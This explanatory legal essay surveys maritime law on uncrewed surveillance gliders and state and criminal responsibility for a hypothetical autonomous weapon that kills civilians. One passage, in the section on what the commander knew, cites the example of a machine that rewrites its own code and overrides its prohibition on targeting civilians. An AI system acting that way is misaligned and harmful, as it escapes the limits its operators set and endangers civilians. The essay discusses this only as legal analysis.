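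This analysis applies in peacetime. Lawyers disagree about whether states at war still owe due regard to a neutral state's resource rights when they fight in its EEZ. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, retains the duty. The more recent Newport Manual treats it as a peacetime rule and keeps only a general duty of regard for the safety of navigation and overflight.

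### What the vehicle must be able to do

Secrecy makes the duty harder to meet, because a navy that tells the coastal state where its gliders are will lose much of the benefit of sending them. The Chagos tribunal expected consultation in most cases but not all, and a handful of harmless gliders may well be an exception. But the navy alone would then decide whether its gliders are harmless, and the coastal state could not check.

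The lack of a crew adds to the problem. An officer on a surveillance ship can see a line of fishing buoys, hear an angry skipper on the radio and change course. A glider moving at about one knot may not detect the buoys and could hardly avoid them if it did. A remote operator can help as long as the connection works, but a craft that transmits constantly is easier to find.

McKenzie derives three capabilities from these obligations:

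- The vehicle must be able to communicate something about its identity.
- It must be able to signal the purpose of its mission, so that others can tell military surveillance from scientific research.
- It must have some capacity to respond to the economic and environmental interests of the coastal state.

The case for requiring responsiveness is the strongest, because it comes directly from Article 58. The requirement may also be easier to meet than it sounds, since the duty of due regard falls on the state rather than the glider, and the state can do much of the work in advance. It can keep the fleet away from known fishing grounds, change the boundaries with the seasons, and have someone ashore who can order a glider to leave when a complaint arrives. With a careful operator, a simple glider might comply better than a more sophisticated one that nobody monitors.

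The duty to identify the vehicle is more debatable. Crewed submarines travel submerged through foreign EEZs without identifying themselves, since the duty to surface applies only in the territorial sea. It is not obvious why an uncrewed craft should have to reveal more. McKenzie's position makes more sense for a surface glider, because fishermen will run into it and no one will be aboard to tell them whose it is. For an underwater vehicle, the duty would have to depend on the risk it posed to others.

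A signal of military purpose can also be false. Because research requires consent and surveillance does not, an operator that wants to avoid asking has a reason to call its research military. A navy that wants to avoid attention has the opposite incentive. The signal would still be of some use, because the government would be committing itself to an account of what its craft was doing, and others could later hold it to that account.

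### Seizing a glider

In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel pulled an American underwater glider from the South China Sea near USNS *Bowditch*, the ship that had launched it. Bartlett (2018), in *Game of Drones*, calls this the most serious diplomatic incident that uncrewed vehicles had caused up to then. China accused the United States of reconnaissance in waters China claims. The United States replied that the glider had been on routine and lawful operations and had sovereign immunity, so China had broken the law by taking it. China returned the glider after five days of negotiations.

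The incident shows why a test based on purpose is difficult to apply. The Strategist describes the glider's task as oceanographic research, whereas the Pentagon said at the time that it gathered military oceanographic data, such as salinity and temperature. If the glider was doing research, it needed consent, though perhaps from the Philippines rather than China. The Pentagon put the seizure about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay, well within 200 nautical miles of the Philippine coast.

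According to *Regulatory Obsolescence in the Technological Age*, China also offered a less ambitious explanation, that it had merely detained an unknown craft to identify it. That was hard to believe because the *Bowditch* was close by and its crew was asking for the glider back. The same explanation would be much more plausible if a navy found an unmarked device floating alone, so navies have a selfish reason to build in the identification that McKenzie recommends.

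Immunity is less certain than the American protest implied. UNCLOS gives it to government ships, but a glider may be too small and simple to count as a ship. If so, according to The Strategist, international law does not entirely settle whether the glider has immunity as state property. The United States says that it does, and has made the same complaint against Iran. China's practice is less consistent with a broad rule of immunity, since it apparently did not protest when Indonesia kept a glider believed to be Chinese. That silence is weak evidence, however, because a protest would have meant admitting whose glider it was. *Command, Crew, and Code* (2026) continues the debate about larger craft by defending immunity for autonomous warships, which are very different from gliders.

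The United States could show that the seizure was unlawful without proving that the craft had immunity. Immunity protects a craft from powers the other state would otherwise have, and a coastal state has few such powers in the EEZ. It may board and arrest vessels to enforce its laws on fishing and other living resources, and it has some powers over pollution, but UNCLOS gives it no power to confiscate surveillance equipment. If McKenzie is right that surveillance falls within Article 58, the coastal state cannot give itself that power by outlawing surveillance.

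The position is very different inside the territorial sea. McKenzie's 2023 article *Sovereign immunity of uncrewed surveillance vehicles and the limits of enforcement jurisdiction* would allow a state to use force against intruders there. On this view, immunity prevents the state from prosecuting or confiscating a foreign government's craft, but not from using force to stop it spying. Sweden acted on a similar principle in 1982, when its navy dropped depth charges on a suspected foreign submarine in its waters. A coastal state can use force against an uncrewed vehicle without killing anyone, which makes force easier to justify and also more tempting.

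A coastal state that has no right to touch the glider outside the twelve-mile limit may have a right to destroy it inside, and a strong current could carry a small glider across by accident. McKenzie's argument gives the operator a good reason to know exactly where its gliders are and to be able to turn them round. It should also make coastal states hesitate to treat every intrusion as deliberate.

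A court is unlikely to resolve these disagreements between the two main opponents. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, and China has used Article 298 to exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement.

### Allies

The gliders may also belong to one state and serve another. This raises the problem of a state's responsibility for helping an ally, which McKenzie and Massingham discussed in their 2023 article on AUKUS. Surveillance at sea is a likely setting for this problem. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* describes a joint project to develop payloads for the uncrewed undersea fleets of all three countries, and a system that would combine sonar, satellite and other data. UNSW (2026) suggests that the success of AUKUS may depend on whether the allies' legal and political systems can accommodate such integrated action.

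Suppose American gliders disrupt a fishing ground in a foreign EEZ while Australian analysts use the gliders' data to direct them to new positions. Australia would be responsible for its help only if it knew the circumstances that made the American conduct unlawful. Because due regard depends on local conditions, an ally that only receives the data may not know that anything is wrong, but one that helps plan the mission would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

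### Has cheap surveillance become uncontroversial?

In 2021 McKenzie suggested that cheap vehicles might eventually make surveillance in foreign EEZs uncontroversial. This is plausible. Bartlett reports that the maritime analyst Mark Valencia argued that coastal states found American and Chinese drones provocative because they could not obtain the technology themselves. If so, cheaper gliders should reduce the resentment, and a government that watches its neighbours' waters has less reason to object to similar surveillance by them.

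The vehicles have spread, and the Bluebottles that Australia is preparing for submarine hunting come close to McKenzie's example. But the controversy has not gone away. In April 2025 the Philippine Navy said that submersible drones fishermen had recovered since 2022 had probably been gathering intelligence, and it linked them to China. This is an imperfect test of McKenzie's suggestion, because one of the drones turned up near Masbate, well inside the archipelago, where the Philippines has sovereignty and not just rights over resources. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, also expects friction. She hypothesises that UMVs with both civilian and military uses fit poorly with maritime law when states use them in the "gray zone" of hostile activity short of war. On this account, the trouble comes from uncertainty about the vehicles' purpose, which a lower price does not remove.

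However, cheap uncrewed vehicles may have made these disputes less dangerous. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft over the EEZ off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board for eleven days. When China seized an underwater glider in 2016, no one was on board, and China held the glider for five days.

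## An AI-enabled weapon that harms civilians: who must answer

Suppose an army buys a ground robot that, once a soldier activates it, finds and attacks armed vehicles without further human input. Government lawyers review the weapon and approve it. Some months later, during a war, a commander sends it into a farming district for two hours to stop enemy gun trucks. The robot destroys three of them, but its software also misclassifies an irrigation pipe on the roof of a pickup as a mounted gun. The robot fires on the pickup and kills a family of five.

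The robot comes from a scenario in a 2020 post that McKenzie co-wrote with Liivoja, Massingham and others. The pickup and the family are additions to it. Nobody wanted the family to die, and no part of the robot broke, so this case is harder than one in which a commander aims at civilians.

### Approving the weapon

An army may be at fault for owning such a weapon if the weapon itself is unlawful. Liivoja and colleagues found no rule that bans autonomous weapon systems as a class, although the rules on anti-personnel mines and booby-traps may cover some of them. They took no position on whether states should adopt a ban. Where no specific ban applies, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it falls under one of three general prohibitions. These cover weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, weapons that by their nature strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and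 weapons that their users intend or expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

Reviewers apply these prohibitions to the weapon's normal intended use. They cannot approve an indiscriminate weapon just because it could be used lawfully in an empty desert, and they need not reject an ordinary one because it might fail in rare conditions. One mistake about a pipe therefore does not make the robot unlawful, but frequent mistakes in the places where the army meant to use it might. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, accepts that self-learning weapons could be indiscriminate, and so prohibited, if their targeting is highly unpredictable. She also cites the weapons lawyer William Boothby for the view that even a weapon unable to tell civilian from military objects would pass review if the army meant to use it only where there were no civilian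 objects. The outcome of a review then depends heavily on what the army writes down as the intended use.

Human Rights Watch has also relied on the Martens Clause in calling for a ban. The clause protects people under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers a case. Liivoja and colleagues think it has had limited relevance to weapons since 1977, when states wrote the general rules on weapons into the Additional Protocols. They may dismiss it too quickly, since states repeated the clause in Additional Protocol I itself and the International Court of Justice later called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Tattersall and Copeland note that lawyers have never agreed on what the clause means, but still consider it good practice for a review to record any evidence that a weapon offends public conscience.

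### What a weapons review must establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". For an ordinary shell, reviewers need facts such as its range, its effects and how often it fails. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, Massingham and McKenzie expect a review of an autonomous weapon to also cover the data used to program or train it, its predictability, and any evidence that it teaches itself.

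Predictability is probably the hardest of these to measure. Tattersall and Copeland discuss it in a chapter on autonomous cyber capabilities, which are programs that pursue a set goal on computer systems without real-time human control. They suggest measuring whether the software performs as it did in testing, and how far people can anticipate its individual actions where it will operate. Reviewers should also consider unintended but foreseeable harmful side effects. Before software can apply a legal standard, someone has to turn the standard into a number, such as 98 or 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective. Tattersall and Copeland expect states to set the number above the legal minimum for now. A robot that classifies trucks raises much the same problem.

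A single accuracy percentage can be misleading, however. Suppose the robot classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly in tests, whether or not they are armed, and the farming district contains 20 armed vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. If the robot encounters all of them, it will recognise nearly all the armed vehicles but also misclassify about 20 civilian ones as armed, so roughly half its targets will be civilian. In an area with no civilian traffic, the same software would make no such mistakes. Reviewers cannot know where commanders will send the robot, so they need to report separate error rates for armed and civilian vehicles and describe the test conditions.

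A review normally ends in clearance, refusal, or clearance with conditions, such as a geographical limit or a requirement of human control. The lawyers might clear the robot for zones without civilians and require further approval for anywhere else. Tattersall and Copeland also want each decision to specify whether the system needs another review and what would trigger it. This is particularly important for a system that keeps learning, because the weapon a commander deploys may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers approved it.

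### Deciding to use it

Approval does not make every later attack lawful. Liivoja and colleagues place the duty to take precautions on the person who uses the weapon, who must be reasonably confident about what it will do in the circumstances. The post suggests borrowing the standard of reasonableness from the proportionality rule. A commander who fires a tested artillery round at a verified target, well away from civilians, is not responsible if it misfires and kills civilians. The post also acknowledges that some autonomous weapons may be so unpredictable that nobody could use them lawfully.

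The scenario in the post places the robot in three environments. Liivoja and colleagues see no legal problem with using it in a zone that soldiers have secured and patrol to keep civilians out. They consider its use legally problematic in a dense city with unrest and crime. They think particular settings could make its use possible on farmland with a heavy military presence, where farmers carry guns against predatory animals. As with due regard at sea, no fixed setting satisfies the duty everywhere.

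The pickup was on farmland. The commander could have confined the robot to a road that only enemy trucks were using, or had it report vehicles and wait for a person's approval before firing. If the tests had shown that the robot confused pipes with guns, sending it among farms without any such limit would be hard to defend. Liivoja and colleagues cite Aegis, a combat system on warships, as proof that users can understand a highly autonomous weapon well enough to use it lawfully. But a warship's surroundings are usually much emptier than a farming district, so experience with Aegis gives limited reassurance about the robot.

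The defender must also take precautions, under Article 58 of the Protocol. In *Taking care against the computer* (2021), McKenzie and Massingham read this duty as covering hostile military operations in general, because an enemy can disable a computer system without physically damaging it. A state should put military and civilian communications on separate networks where possible. It should also consider "digital markings", which would identify a protected system to hostile code much as a red cross identifies a hospital. States have to do most of this in advance, since an automated operation may leave almost no time to react.

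Extending this idea to the robot is an inference, but farm vehicles could in principle carry a signal that a weapon's sensors recognise. The signal would protect them only if the attacker had designed the weapon to look for it, and enemy gun trucks could carry the same transmitter. An attacker also could not treat a missing signal as permission to fire, because an unmarked pickup is still a civilian vehicle.

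### What the commander knew

Massingham and McKenzie's chapter *Testing Knowledge* (2022) is about how such a case would fare at the ICC. In general, the prosecution must prove that the accused intended the prohibited result or knew it was "virtually certain"; recklessness is not enough. A commander who deliberately uses a robot to attack civilians commits a crime, but one who takes a bad risk with it probably does not.

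Massingham and McKenzie argue that weapons reviews can help prove what a commander knew. Before a strike, a review produces a record of how the weapon behaves. The prosecution must then connect that record to the accused, so Massingham and McKenzie want armed forces to document who received which findings and to make this information available to investigators. They accept that some users will receive less detail than others. If a commander had read a warning that the weapon fires on any vehicle carrying a long tube, and knew that farmers were moving pipes that morning, a court might well infer that the commander was virtually certain the weapon would harm them.

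An error rate is much weaker evidence of intent. A commander who knows that the robot misclassifies two vehicles in a hundred knows about a risk, which suggests recklessness at most. If the robot will encounter a thousand civilian vehicles, it is almost certain to misclassify at least one, but it is less clear that knowing this amounts to intending to attack civilians.

The review may also help a commander's defence. Massingham and McKenzie give the example of a machine that rewrites its own code and overrides a prohibition on targeting civilians. If the machine did this after its review, the favourable test results would suggest that the commander had good reason to trust it. Commanders are also harder to convict when there is no record of warnings because the army never passed any on to them.

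Gaeta is somewhat more optimistic about prosecution. She argues that the physical act in these war crimes is launching the attack, which a person always does, however autonomous the weapon. Only the mental element is in doubt, and a commander who keeps using a weapon that has already hit civilians by mistake might satisfy it. Lawyers disagree about whether intent in the crime of attacking civilians includes serious risk-taking. If it does, a record of known error rates would help prosecutors much more. Gaeta also mentions, as an idea that still needs exploring, that Article 36 might impose duties on individuals, so that people who failed to review a weapon properly could be prosecuted.

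*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) accepts that AI accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes when no human had intent or knowledge. It replies to the international criminal lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who expects autonomous weapons to target more accurately than people and compares their mistakes with human ones. The comparison is fair in the pickup case, since a human gunner who honestly mistook the pipe for a gun would also lack intent. But in either case, the family's relatives would have to seek an answer from the state.

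### Attributing the strike to the state

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, soldiers' official acts count as acts of the state, even when the soldiers disobey orders. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts" by members of its armed forces, which some lawyers think includes soldiers' private acts.

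On this basis the strike on the pickup is plainly the state's act, because its soldiers launched the robot as part of a military operation. But according to Gaeta, Boutin (2023) argues in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that attribution requires a causal link between what a human did and the breach. Boutin finds that link when an operator controls the weapon. She also finds it when an operator can only override the weapon, or when software merely advises, because senior officials decided to use the system and set its limits. If nobody can intervene after activation, she considers the link too weak and would instead treat the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control, by analogy with Article 8 of the Commission's text, which covers people who are not state organs.

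Gaeta replies that Boutin already accepts a high-level decision to use a system as a sufficient cause when an operator has little real power to intervene, so it is unclear why the same decision should not suffice when the operator has none. More fundamentally, Gaeta argues that the Commission deliberately made attribution a legal question and not a causal one. A state cannot physically act, so the law has to specify whose conduct counts as the state's. A soldier's use of a weapon counts because the soldier is performing a state function, whatever happens inside the software.

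Gaeta's argument is convincing for weapons that armed forces use. Pacholska also finds, in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), that existing military AI raises no unique problem of state responsibility. In her view, the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon. She makes an exception for a possible future weapon that could change its own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, and suggests treating it much like a state organ. Gaeta would regard even that weapon as a tool. The state is responsible under either theory, but Gaeta's is simpler because it does not require the law to treat a machine as an agent.

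Pacholska notes that a few scholars disagree. They think a state would need direct and effective control over a fully autonomous machine before the machine's conduct could count as the state's. Jaemin Lee, another international lawyer, considers the question unsettled.

McKenzie and Samuli Haataja discuss the challenges of allocating international legal responsibility for autonomous cyber capabilities that use AI in "The computer did it, not me!" (2025), a chapter that the University of Queensland lists among McKenzie's publications. The chapter is about cyber operations, not robots or missiles.

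Haataja had already written alone about attribution in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility*. His examples include Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly came from the United States and Israel and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. The facility's computers were not connected to an outside network, so the software had to find its targets and act without real-time control. He also discusses Mayhem, which won an American cyber security contest in 2016 and whose choices about which weaknesses to repair often surprised its developers. Haataja concludes that such autonomy does not change how the law applies to the state and the people who act for it. Even if a state gave software some legal personality, he thinks the link to its human creators would be enough for attribution.

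In a later paper, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja describes autonomy as control that people exercise in advance. This reasoning seems to apply to the robot too, though that is an inference from work on software. Physical weapons may even be the easier case, because investigators often struggle to establish who carried out a cyber operation, and they wouldn't have that difficulty if they knew whose army sent the robot.

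### Finding a breach

The relatives must still show that the strike breached an obligation. Pacholska sees this as the real difficulty, because the effect of mistakes under IHL is uncertain. Some lawyers argue that the rules on targeting implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes. If they are right, the strike might not breach the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta, however, thinks such a mistake does not excuse a breach of that ban.

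A claim need not depend on this dispute. If the commander ignored test results or failed to limit the robot's area of operation, the state may have breached its duty to take precautions. If the lawyers never tested the robot around farm vehicles, though they knew the army would use it there, the state may have breached Article 36. Pacholska accepts that, in some conditions, a state could be responsible under that article for an overlooked design failure. Boutin also discusses a state's responsibility for failing to ensure, when it develops or acquires AI systems, that they comply with the law.

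The state might plead force majeure, which excuses conduct that an irresistible force or unforeseen event has made unavoidable. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but Gaeta doubts that an autonomous weapon's mistake would easily meet the strict conditions. The plea would be weak for the robot that hit the pickup, because the robot was working as designed and testing could have revealed its tendency to make such mistakes.

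Proof may be the relatives' biggest obstacle, because armies rarely publish how they chose a target. Gaeta warns that opaque software would make this secrecy worse, especially if states could deny responsibility for whatever they could not explain. The records that Massingham and McKenzie want for criminal trials would also help if the state released them, because they could show what the army as a whole knew even if no single commander knew enough to be guilty. Domestic law may offer another route to accountability. McKenzie's 2022 article on workplace health and safety law examines how automated and autonomous technologies challenge the Australian Defence Force's compliance with that law.

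### When the computer only advises

Suppose instead that the software identifies the pickup as a gun truck and recommends an attack, and an officer approves it. The software is then a decision support system, and the weapon may be an ordinary missile. The strike is even more clearly the state's act, and a person has plainly decided on it. But Boutin doubts that operators in this position can realistically reject the system's recommendation. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) refers to reports that AI-assisted targeting may have shortened military planning during strikes against Iran, which raises the concern that lawyers had very little time to review the attacks.

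McKenzie's research has moved towards systems of this kind. In *Computing the Laws of War* (2024), he proposes using ideas from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies influence each other, to investigate how the laws of war and military computing have shaped one another. He concentrates on the Additional Protocols and argues that this history makes the law's values easier to see and criticise. In July 2026, he and Liivoja presented a conference paper in Wellington on the law of armed conflict and decision support systems in targeting.

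The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target shows why the relationship might matter. An army's equipment partly determines what is feasible. Software that can compare the pickup with hours of earlier drone footage may make a more thorough check feasible, and the law would then require the officer to use it. If the army uses the same software mainly to approve more targets per hour, the officer may have less time to look at each one.
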